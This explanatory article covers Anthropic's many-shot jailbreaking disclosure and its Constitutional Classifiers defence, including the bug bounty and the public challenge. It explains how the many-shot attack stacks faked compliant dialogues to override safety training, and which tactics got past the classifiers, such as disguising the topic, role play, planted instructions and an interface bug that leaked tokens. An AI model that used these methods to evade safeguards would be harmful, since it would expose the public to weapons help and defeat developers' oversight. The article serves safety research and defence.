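# Anthropic's many-shot jailbreaking disclosure and Constitutional Classifiers, 2024–2025

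## April 2024: Anthropic publishes many-shot jailbreaking

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a large amount of text, then train it further to act as an assistant. This further training includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safety training taught it to refuse. Developers search for jailbreaks and ask outsiders to search too. Attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses is called red teaming.

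Models also pick up patterns from the prompt. Given a few English words with their French translations, a model will translate the next word, with no change to the model itself. This is called in-context learning, and each example in the prompt is called a shot. The number of shots that fit depends on the model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. This is measured in tokens. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By early 2024, some held a million or more, according to Anthropic's blog post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2 April 2024).

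Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used that post and an accompanying paper to describe a jailbreak that the longer context windows had made possible. Ten months later, it published Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks in general, and invited the public to try to break it.

### Why hundreds of examples can outweigh safety training

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes a simple attack. The attacker fills one long prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with hundreds of harmful requests, then adds the real request at the end. The researchers generated their examples with an internal "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no safety training.

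A model's reply depends on both its training and its prompt. Safety training makes refusal by far the most likely reply to a harmful request, but the invented dialogue makes compliance more likely by showing an assistant that complies in every exchange. A handful of exchanges has little effect, but hundreds can have a large one, because the attacker can keep adding examples while the effect of safety training stays fixed. Anil and colleagues cite a more general theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023), which holds that if a model weighs its context as a Bayesian reasoner weighs evidence, some sufficiently long prompt can elicit any behaviour the model is capable of.

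The researchers also tested the idea indirectly by measuring how models improved on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, as the number of examples grew. They found the same kind of curve as for the attack, and took this as some evidence that the two share a mechanism. If they do, a defence that weakens the attack may also weaken the useful ability to learn from examples.

### What the tests found

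Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. The team generated about 10,000 harmful questions in four categories and used a prompted copy of Claude 2.0 to classify whether each reply was a refusal. Its labels matched human labels about 98% of the time. The researchers reported that the attack failed completely with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. Anil and colleagues published the final version of the paper, which gives more detailed success rates, at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later in 2024.

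| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

"Consistently" therefore means about half of attempts, with wide differences between topics. The rates were still rising at the longest prompts, which were about 70,000 tokens. Other behaviour required far fewer shots. About 8 were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult the user in more than half of its replies to innocent questions.

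To compare developers, the team asked Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy. Around 128 shots were enough for all five models to give the undesirable answers, and with enough shots the rate of such answers approached 100%. This is good evidence that the weakness was general, but weaker evidence that all five models would give dangerous instructions. Answering a personality question doesn't help anyone do harm, and the researchers tested requests for harmful help only on Claude.

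None of the five models came from Google, but Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier* reported that the attack worked on Google's Gemini. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Reveals 'Many-Shot Jailbreaking' Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2024), also lists Google DeepMind's models among those affected. Anil and colleagues explain in a footnote that they could not evaluate Google DeepMind's models because those models did not provide the probability readings their method needed. The error may have come from the paper's abstract, which names Google DeepMind, but only as one of the companies that had deployed longer context windows.

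Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models tended to need fewer examples before the jailbreak worked. This fits the explanation from in-context learning, since larger models are often better at that too. The team found the trend worrying because the largest models could also do the most harm.

### The power law, and why training only delayed the attack

Counting successes reveals little when nearly every attempt fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to particular harmful answers, written in advance. They expressed it as a negative log-probability, which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law in the number of shots, n:

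average negative log-probability = C n^(−α) + K

C sets where the curve starts, and the exponent α sets how fast the resistance falls as examples accumulate. K is a floor, so if it is above zero, no number of examples can bring the typical probability to 1. If K is zero, the relation is a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes, with C determining the line's intercept and α its slope.

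An example with invented numbers shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and that the formula gives the chance of any harmful answer. At 1 shot the average is 10, so the typical probability (the geometric mean) is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. At 16 shots the average is 10/4 = 2.5 and the probability is 8%. At 256 shots the average is 10/16 = 0.625 and the probability is 54%. The table adds two hypothetical kinds of safety training, one that doubles C and one that halves α.

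| Shots (invented example) | No extra training | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 0.0000002% | 0.005% |
| 16 | 8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 256 | 54% | 29% | 8% |
| 1,024 | 73% | 54% | 17% |

Doubling C looks very effective in a 1-shot test, where it cuts the attack's chance of success to about two in a billion, but the attacker can get back to 54% with 1,024 shots, a prompt only four times as long as before. Halving α changes nothing at 1 shot, but the attacker then needs 65,536 shots to reach 54%.

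Anil and colleagues followed models through ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and through reinforcement learning, in which it earns rewards for them. Both raised the intercept, meaning that a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt contained no examples. But the slope stayed about as steep, so adding examples still raised the chance of a harmful answer at nearly the old rate. The team then fine-tuned a model on harmless replies to the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten examples, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. This gave the same result, as did reinforcement learning on similar prompts.

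Delaying the attack has some value because every model has a finite context window, and a high enough intercept could push the necessary prompt beyond it. The researchers acknowledge this, but they also found that combining the attack with another known jailbreak shortened the prompt it needed, which would offset part of the gain. Context windows were also growing. The researchers' claim about prompts of any length relies on extending a fitted line well past 30 shots, and they left open the possibility that a different kind of fine-tuning would work better.

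### Defences that change the prompt

The most effective defence in the paper changed the prompt rather than the model. The team tested two defences of this kind on 205-shot prompts in the deception category, where the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt lowered the rate only to 54%, while adding written warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%.

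That is a large effect for such an easy measure, but it comes from one category of request on one model. The baseline also varied, as the same category at the same length gave 73% in the main experiment. The researchers did not measure the warnings' side effects, which they left to future work. A model that reads a caution with every long prompt might refuse harmless requests or handle legitimate examples less well.

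Anthropic's blog post described the result differently, attributing the drop from 61% to 2% to methods involving "classification and modification of the prompt". This suggests a system that detects a suspicious prompt and then changes it. The paper's defence only adds text, and the paper mentions no detection step in the experiment. Press reports followed the blog, and Live Science described a new layer that classifies and modifies prompts. Anthropic may well have used a detector in its products so that only suspicious prompts received the warning, but the 2% result is evidence only for the warning. Tests of filtering by separate classifiers came in 2025.

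### Later research on the attack

The finding that training cannot change the slope did not hold in a later study. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 4,000 examples that mixed attacks followed by proper refusals with ordinary conversations. (Panickssery was also an author of the 2024 paper.) They also used input sanitisation, which strips from a user's text the markers that separate speakers' turns. Each measure flattened the slope, and together they worked best. With 48 shots on one set of harmful questions, the original model replied appropriately about 55% of the time and the fine-tuned model 98%. On the insult test, the figures were about 4% and at least 97%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the 2024 result to their training data, which included attacks adapted to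 the sanitisation.

The fine-tuned model learned from harmless examples as well as before and refused fewer innocent requests, although AI judges preferred the original model's style in long ordinary conversations. It is less clear how well the defense holds up in longer prompts. The researchers tested it with a window of 8,192 tokens, which held about 48 shots, and on one of their four datasets the attack still grew somewhat more effective as shots were added. They projected that the fine-tuned model would begin to fail on those questions at around 256 shots, so the defense would again delay the attack, though for longer.

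Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, questioned whether in-context learning explains the attack. They tested open models from Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that the length of the prompt mattered more than its content. Harmless or even meaningless filler could work as well as harmful examples, which in-context learning of compliance cannot explain, because such filler contains no compliance to learn. Success also rose and fell as prompts grew longer, rather than climbing steadily as a power law would predict. But most of these experiments added an instruction that pushed the model towards compliance, so they did not test quite the same attack as Anil and colleagues. One comparison suggests how both accounts could be true. A Llama model without instruction training was more vulnerable to harmful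 examples than to harmless ones, as the 2024 theory predicts, while its instruction-tuned counterpart resisted the harmful examples better and the harmless ones worse. Instruction training may have reduced the model's vulnerability to harmful examples while leaving, or creating, a vulnerability to long prompts with harmless content.

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) describes the mechanism behind many-shot jailbreaking as still unexplained. Its working theory is that examples in a prompt act on a model much as fine-tuning would, causing its behaviour to drift. On that basis, it proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour to the prompt, with no retraining. This closely resembles the refusal examples that had barely helped Claude 2.0.

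Whether the attack still works depends on the model. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested it on o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason in a hidden chain of thought before answering. On a set of misuse requests, it succeeded less than 5% of the time, and up to 25% when the team reworded the requests. The researchers also used many-shot prompts to make the models answer arithmetic problems incorrectly. Longer prompts made this more likely to succeed, but at any given prompt length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model used more computation for reasoning. Extra computation did not clearly help with the misuse requests. Zaremba and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity in the requests, as even human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules.

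Wu and Xiang (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that more reasoning makes a model less robust when attackers can see the intermediate steps. Their result covers attacks in general, not many-shot prompts specifically.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that the pattern persisted in unmodified models, which gave more harmful answers as the number of shots rose from 0 to 256. The experiment also found that a model that loses track of the task may repeat harmful text from the prompt. Common scoring methods count this as a successful jailbreak, even though the attacker has learned nothing new, which makes success rates from different papers hard to compare.

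### The disclosure and the case for it

Anthropic briefed other AI developers on the jailbreak before publishing it, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. It also shared the details in confidence with researchers at universities and competing companies. In the final version of the paper, Anil and colleagues add that they held a "responsible disclosure meeting" with many language model providers, where they also presented their findings on defences.

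Anthropic then went public, and gave four reasons for doing so. It wanted the vulnerability fixed as soon as possible and expected wider knowledge of it to speed the work. It hoped to foster a culture in which developers and researchers share such exploits openly. It thought someone else would probably find the attack soon, because it was very simple and others had already studied short versions of it. It also judged that current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks but future ones might, so this was the time to work on jailbreaks.

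In their statement on broader impacts, Anil and colleagues acknowledge that malicious actors "can easily adopt" the method, but say they believe the benefits of disclosure "currently" outweigh the risk. A commentator in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researchers detail how 'many-shot jailbreaking' can manipulate AI responses* (2024) asks why it should matter if a model explains lock-picking, when anyone can find the information elsewhere. That is a fair objection for lock-picking, but it is weaker for knowledge that takes expertise to find and assemble.

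The case for withholding the research is that Anthropic published it before anyone had shown a complete fix. Its fine-tuning had failed, and its one strong defence had unknown drawbacks. Attackers also did not need a laboratory's resources, since freely available models without safety training could write the examples. The basic attack required API access, because consumer products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented dialogue history. This requirement kept out casual users but would hardly have stopped a determined attacker.

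Keeping the attack secret, however, would probably have protected little. It can be described in one sentence, so Anthropic could not have warned people about it without revealing how to do it. Two groups had described a shorter version in 2023, and others were already studying what models learn from very long lists of examples. Publication also led to the outside research Anthropic had hoped for, including a fine-tuning method better than Anthropic's and a serious challenge to its explanation of the attack. For this attack at that time, the argument for publishing looks stronger. The fourth reason for publishing was always temporary, though, and would not apply to an equally simple attack on a model capable of catastrophic harm.

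The private briefings are harder to assess because Anthropic did not name the companies it briefed, say how long before publication it briefed them, or report what any of them changed. It said that it had put mitigations in place on its own systems but did not specify them. Kim and colleagues note that Meta later reported better resistance to the attack in Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that their models had not been trained to resist it, though the company may have protected its products in some other way.

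## February 2025: how Constitutional Classifiers work and how they were first tested

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a set of voluntary commitments, sets conditions for releasing more dangerous models that might be developed in the future. Under its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a model needs stronger safeguards before release if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Red teamers must first attack those safeguards, and the results must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to extract seriously dangerous information consistently. The policy doesn't specify a minimum number of hours for this testing or a score that counts as passing. It also requires several layers of defence and quick repairs after a jailbreak,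 so no single layer has to be perfect.

Constitutional Classifiers were Anthropic's attempt to build one of those layers. They remain a baseline because Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to keep classifiers at least as robust as these first ones.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out specifically to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a domain and draw out highly detailed, specific harmful information. They base this definition on what they think a novice would need to make a weapon. A novice can't check the science, so the answers have to be reliably accurate. Making a weapon involves many different problems, so the model has to help with nearly all of them. The help also has to be detailed, because general knowledge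 doesn't tell anyone how to carry out a procedure. A universal jailbreak meets all these conditions and in effect turns the model into a helpful-only one. By this standard, a defence can let some harmful answers through and still succeed.

### Building the classifiers

The researchers first tried fine-tuning the model on successful attacks, but what it learned didn't reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. They therefore left the model unchanged and added two classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the answer. Each classifier is a language model fine-tuned to score text for harm.

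The training data start from a constitution, a written list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. In the published version, which deals with chemical weapons, the forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals, and evading the controls on buying them. The permitted list includes school chemistry, medicines and cooking. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because these classifiers are meant to block only chemical weapons content, and the model's own safety training has to handle other harmful requests.

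Sharma and colleagues found that training on examples from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%, so the list mattered for security as well as convenience. They set each classifier's threshold to keep false alarms below a limit. A classifier that mistakes harmless chemistry for the forbidden kind needs a laxer threshold to stay below that limit, and so misses more attacks.

A helpful-only model used the constitution to write questions that spanned both lists, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any accidental refusals. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that an early version of the training set held about 70,000 prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The researchers then made the examples more varied by translating them, paraphrasing them,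 rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks and combining these changes. They also added harmless text from contractors.

For the prototype, the team added automated red teaming, in which a helpful-only model uses descriptions of known jailbreaks to write new ones, including long conversations. Many of these attacks produced harmful replies that didn't answer the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. So the team kept only attacks whose replies overlapped enough with a helpful-only model's answer. It balanced them with harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. Together, the attacks and harmless questions made up less than 2% of the training data.

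Because nearly all the data come from the written lists, Anthropic can extend the defence to a new threat by editing the lists and generating new examples.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

After every token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If this score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer at that point. Claude's answers appear as the model produces them, so a check at the end would either delay every answer or come too late.

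Suppose an answer has T tokens and a label y, which is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Training minimises this loss:

loss = λ · L_NTP + Σ L_BCE(y, p_k), summed over k = 1, 2, …, T

p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. L_BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is the penalty for a poor estimate. It equals −ln(p_k) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − p_k) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes are penalised most. These penalties are summed over all tokens, so the total is lower if the classifier classifies the whole answer correctly early on. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly. It acts as a regulariser, a term that discourages the model from fitting its training examples too closely, and λ sets its weight.

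Two natural definitions of p_k are the score at token k alone and the highest score so far. Suppose a harmless answer of four tokens receives the invented scores 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With separate scores, the penalties add up to about 1.9. With the running maximum, the values become 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and the total penalty rises to about 4.9. The larger penalty reflects the damage a single false alarm does in use, since a threshold of 0.5 would cut this answer off at the second token regardless of the later scores. But with the running maximum, training corrects only the highest-scoring token, which can make it unstable. Sharma and colleagues began with separate scores and shifted gradually to the running maximum, completing the change three-quarters of the way through training.

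This design gave up some accuracy for speed. The researchers found that both classifiers performed better when they gave their verdict as a predicted word, as the input classifier does. The output classifier instead gives a numerical score at each token, which made it simpler to check an answer while it was still being generated.

The output classifier also evaluates the answer without the prompt, so it could miss harmful content written in a private code. The team therefore trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up coded communication, whatever the code was for. This did not fully solve the problem. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the design with one that evaluates the prompt and answer together.

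### The closed bug bounty

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. It announced the programme on 8 August 2024 (Axios, *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024) and ran it with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, according to its *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*.

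Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applications. Sharma and colleagues count 183 of them as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the prototype, to answer ten CBRN questions. To grade their answers, the team had helpful-only models answer each question, listed the key points those answers had in common, and used an AI grader to count how many of them a participant's answer contained. An answer earned money if it scored at least half as much as the average helpful-only answer. Participants received a description of the system's architecture. For most of the programme, they could also learn which of their answers had passed and then resubmit once, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

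The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. They based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated against 69 participants' own reports of their hours, which may be overstated. The "over 3,000" hours in the paper's abstract is close to the bottom of the interval.

Participants submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. No report answered all ten questions at even half the detail of a helpful-only model. The team set aside 28 reports that were invalid, off-topic or replaced by later versions. Of the remaining 85, nine answered more than six questions at half detail. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so a different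 set of ten might have produced a different result.

None of the successful attacks used many-shot jailbreaking. Participants did better by rewording questions until they seemed innocent, or by eliciting very long answers that happened to contain many of the grader's key points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that participants mostly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers, and that many high-scoring answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggested. This is plausible, since a question vague enough to pass the filter may get an equally vague answer. But the conclusion rests on the team's own reading of the reports, and the weakness in the grading also makes "half the detail" a rough measure that could overstate or understate an answer's usefulness.

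One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but the fault would have been just as useful to an attacker. The finding that nobody broke the prototype therefore applies to its classifiers, not to the whole system that participants attacked.

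A larger problem was that the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. Any filter can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything, so the bounty showed only that very strict classifiers could resist skilled people for thousands of hours. It left open whether classifiers practical enough to deploy could do the same.

The team replayed a random 10% of the bounty prompts against different configurations to find out how much each part of the system contributed. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a helpful-only model.

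| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| With safety training | about 14% |
| With safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

These prompts failed 84% of the time even against a model with no defences. Participants had written them to get past classifiers, and the researchers suspect that the rewording often changed the question so much that the reply no longer answered the original one. The rewording also explains the small effect of safety training, since a model has little reason to refuse a question that looks innocent. The comparison is good evidence that the classifiers provided most of the protection against these particular attacks, but it understates how well safety training protects against undisguised requests.

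### A cheaper second version

Sharma and colleagues then built classifiers that a company could afford to run. They made them from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, expanded the permitted list, used a larger and more varied set of training data, and reset the thresholds. They tested two sets, one covering the same CBRN subjects as the prototype and the other covering only chemical weapons. Most of the published results come from the chemical weapons set.

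| System | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | How the team tested its resistance |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN prototype | about 44% | Bug bounty |
| Improved CBRN classifiers | about 1.74% | Replayed bounty prompts |
| Improved chemical-weapons classifiers | 0.38 percentage points above the unguarded model | Automated attacks |

The chemical-weapons classifiers guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of the automated attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Attacks could succeed more easily than in the bounty, because an answer needed to cover only about a quarter of what a helpful-only model would typically cover. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions. The classifiers also outperformed a full-size Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a filter, even with 32 examples in its prompt.

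Anthropic's blog post and the paper describe the test set differently. The post mentions 10,000 synthetic prompts, while the paper attributes the result to 5,681 held-out attacks, which were built with techniques that the team had kept out of the training data. The smaller set is most likely part of the larger one. An appendix to the paper reports that the system blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attacks, so at most 3.3% can have succeeded. The 4.4% success rate therefore probably comes from the held-out attacks alone, where it would amount to about 250 successes. If so, the post gave the size of the full set but the success rate for only its harder part.

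The appendix also reports a test of whether the output classifier stops answers soon enough. The team cut each blocked answer at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold and had a model judge what the user would already have read. The fragment was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

These tests measured resistance to unfamiliar attacks, but the attacks were fixed in advance. People can study a refusal and try something else, and the bounty participants had done this only against the prototype. The evidence of low overhead came from a different system, and there was no evidence from human attackers on that system until Anthropic opened a public demo on the day it published the blog post.

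The increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested. Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant, but because a filter can only add refusals, the uncertainty is about the size of the increase, not whether there was one. Added refusals were more common in chemistry. The classifiers blocked 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, that the model had not refused. They wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% of the easier chemistry questions in MMLU, another common test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the small ones were not capable enough in advanced chemistry to identify what was dangerous.

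Running the classifiers increased computation by an estimated 23.7%. Nearly all of the increase came from checking users' inputs, because inputs in the sampled conversations averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600.

### From partial answers to a finished weapon

A determined participant could get detailed answers to six questions out of ten, so it isn't obvious that the prototype had prevented much. Sharma and colleagues respond with a simple model in which an attacker must complete N steps in a row to succeed. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with information as detailed as a helpful-only model would give, and a 50% chance with half that detail. Based on their best participant, they suppose that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail on 60% of steps and half detail on the other 40%.

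The chance of completing one step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, compared with 0.95 for someone with a helpful-only model. This modest difference compounds over many steps. Over 10 steps, the chances are 0.77^10, or 7%, and 0.95^10, or 60%. Over 50 steps, they are about 0.0002% and 7.7%, roughly a 36,000-fold reduction. The researchers, who simulated the process and took the median, report a reduction of five orders of magnitude.

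They call the model illustrative and list its simplifications, including the assumption that steps are independent. The following calculations for 50 steps, which keep the paper's other numbers, show that nearly all of the effect depends on that assumption and on the attacker having only one attempt at each step.

| Assumption | Helpful-only model | Guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, one attempt at each | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000 times |
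| Independent steps, up to two attempts at each | 88% | 6.6% | about 13 times |
| Independent steps, up to three attempts at each | 99% | 54% | about 1.8 times |
| Linked steps: a 60% chance of full detail on all of them, otherwise half detail on all | 7.7% | 4.6% | about 1.7 times |

The rows with repeated attempts favor the attacker because they assume that a novice notices each failure, has the means to restart the step and has a fresh chance of success every time. In practice, a mistake in an early step might go unnoticed and ruin everything after it. The paper's 60% also favors the attacker, since it comes from the best of 183 people, who had feedback on their answers. Still, Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking further questions, and even one more attempt removes most of the benefit.

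The row with linked steps describes an attacker who may find a universal jailbreak. Successes on different questions do seem to be linked, because a technique that works on one often works on others. In later red teaming of the same two-classifier design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found four jailbreaks that each got answers to all eight target questions at half detail. In the model, half detail on every step is still nearly useless, because the chance of success over 50 steps is 0.5^50. Full detail on every step would remove all the protection, which is why the researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks.

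The programmer Simon Willison objected to that focus the day the paper came out, writing in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The model supports Anthropic's choice for long processes in which mistakes are final, but it supports Willison's objection when the process is short or when a novice needs help with only a few difficult steps and can find the rest elsewhere. Neither the bounty nor the model establishes which kind of process a real attacker would face.

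Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a way to estimate the risk without multiplying independent steps. A developer would record how long each red teamer takes to obtain answers to a realistic set of harmful requests, then add that time to the time a novice would need for the whole project. The developer would combine this total with an estimate of how long novices are willing to keep trying, to estimate how many would still succeed. This method would treat a universal jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find very differently from one that takes 10 minutes, whereas the bounty's pass mark treated them alike. Its weak point is the estimates of novices' persistence, which would come largely from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues also worked it out for a hypothetical developer rather than for Anthropic's classifiers.

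## February 2025: the public challenge and the dispute over robustness

Anthropic ran its public demo from 3 February 2025, the day it published the paper, to 10 February. It wanted to stress-test the system before using the method in its products. Participants tried to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. As in the closed bounty, an AI grader decided who had passed by comparing the answers they obtained with a helpful-only model's.

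The first question was about safety precautions for handling a nerve agent. When Willison pasted it into R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 answered it and added a disclaimer. Someone who passed the first level had therefore got past Anthropic's safeguards but hadn't necessarily learned anything hard to find.

On the first day of the challenge, a bug in the interface let some people advance without jailbreaking the model, VentureBeat reported. One of them was Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous author of several well-known jailbreaks. The demo offered no money at first, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a user who accused Anthropic of "having the community do your work for you with no reward". On 5 February Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

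Pliny still declined to compete. The notes to a later interview with him, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, list his complaints about interface bugs, failures of the automated judge and moving goalposts, along with his demand for open data. Publishing the data would have let outsiders check the results, but also given everyone a collection of working attacks, some of which might have worked on later versions.

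Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, the first two of which offered no prize. On 9 February Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, announced that someone had done it, but that a universal jailbreak had yet to be found, according to The Decoder (2025). By the end, four entrants had passed every level:

| Entrant | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova (a team) | Universal jailbreak |
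| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline universal |
| Valen Tagliabue (first to pass all eight levels) | Not universal |
| Andres Aldana | Not universal |

The borderline jailbreak worked on the last question only when the attacker supplied parts of the answer, and it needed substantial changes for some of the other questions. The two entrants whose methods didn't count as universal used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The most successful strategies disguised the subject of the conversation, used role play or planted misleading instructions in the prompt. Anthropic paid the two advertised prizes and added $25,000 for the other two entrants, for a total of $55,000.

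### Participants, hours and grading errors

Anthropic counted the participants in two ways.

| | Everyone who tried the demo | Those who passed at least one question |
|---|---|---|
| People | 13,960 | 339 |
| Chats | more than 800,000 | more than 300,000 |
| Estimated hours | more than 10,000 | about 3,700 |
| Share who passed all eight levels | 0.03% | 1.2% |

The main text of Anthropic's results uses the smaller group of 339 people, and a footnote gives the larger one. Anthropic said it wanted to know how the system performed against people with jailbreaking experience. That is sensible, since the 339 spent about 11 hours each on average and everyone else about half an hour. But the filter selects people by success, so it would leave out an expert who spent two days on the first question without passing it. The total for serious effort is probably somewhere between those for the two groups.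 Leike had also given 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours on 9 February as the effort before the first complete pass, so these figures may not cover the whole week.

The grader mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for question four. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. Most people who encountered the problem ran the grader again. Anthropic corrected the errors and regraded the two users who had passed question seven but not question eight, and the number of winners stayed at four. The errors therefore probably did not change the main result, although a wrong verdict on question four could have discouraged someone from continuing.

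### Broken within a week

On launch day, Alex Robey, who studies jailbreaks at Carnegie Mellon University, described the method as "at the frontier of blocking harmful queries" in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anthropic has a new way to protect large language models against jailbreaks* (2025). Six days later, The Decoder reported that someone had bypassed all of the method's security mechanisms. One objection is that a defence announced as blocking 95% of attacks was bypassed within a week.

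Both reports can be right, because the 95% is an average over Anthropic's automated attacks, and an attacker needs only one successful attack and can then reuse it. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The 81.6% reduction reported by TechRadar is the difference in percentage points between the 86% success rate without classifiers and the 4.4% rate with them. The relative reduction is about 95%.

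Human attempts are not independent in this way, and the demo was much harder to beat than that calculation suggests. It measured something closer to the effort needed to break the system. At launch, Anthropic had acknowledged that its classifiers might not stop every universal jailbreak but expected the remaining ones to take far more effort to find. The demo fits that claim but does not show how much more effort was needed, because Anthropic did not run the same contest on an unguarded model. The 86% success rate suggests that such a model would have been broken much sooner.

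No test of this kind can establish that a system has no universal jailbreak. The closed bounty supports the narrower claim that 183 active participants did not find one in the prototype in the time they had. A single universal jailbreak is enough to refute the broader claim, and a participant found one during the demo.

Anthropic gave two reasons why the demo was easier to beat than a real deployment would be. Participants quickly learned from the grader whether an answer was good enough, but someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In a real product, it could watch for users who repeatedly triggered them, investigate, and update the classifiers.

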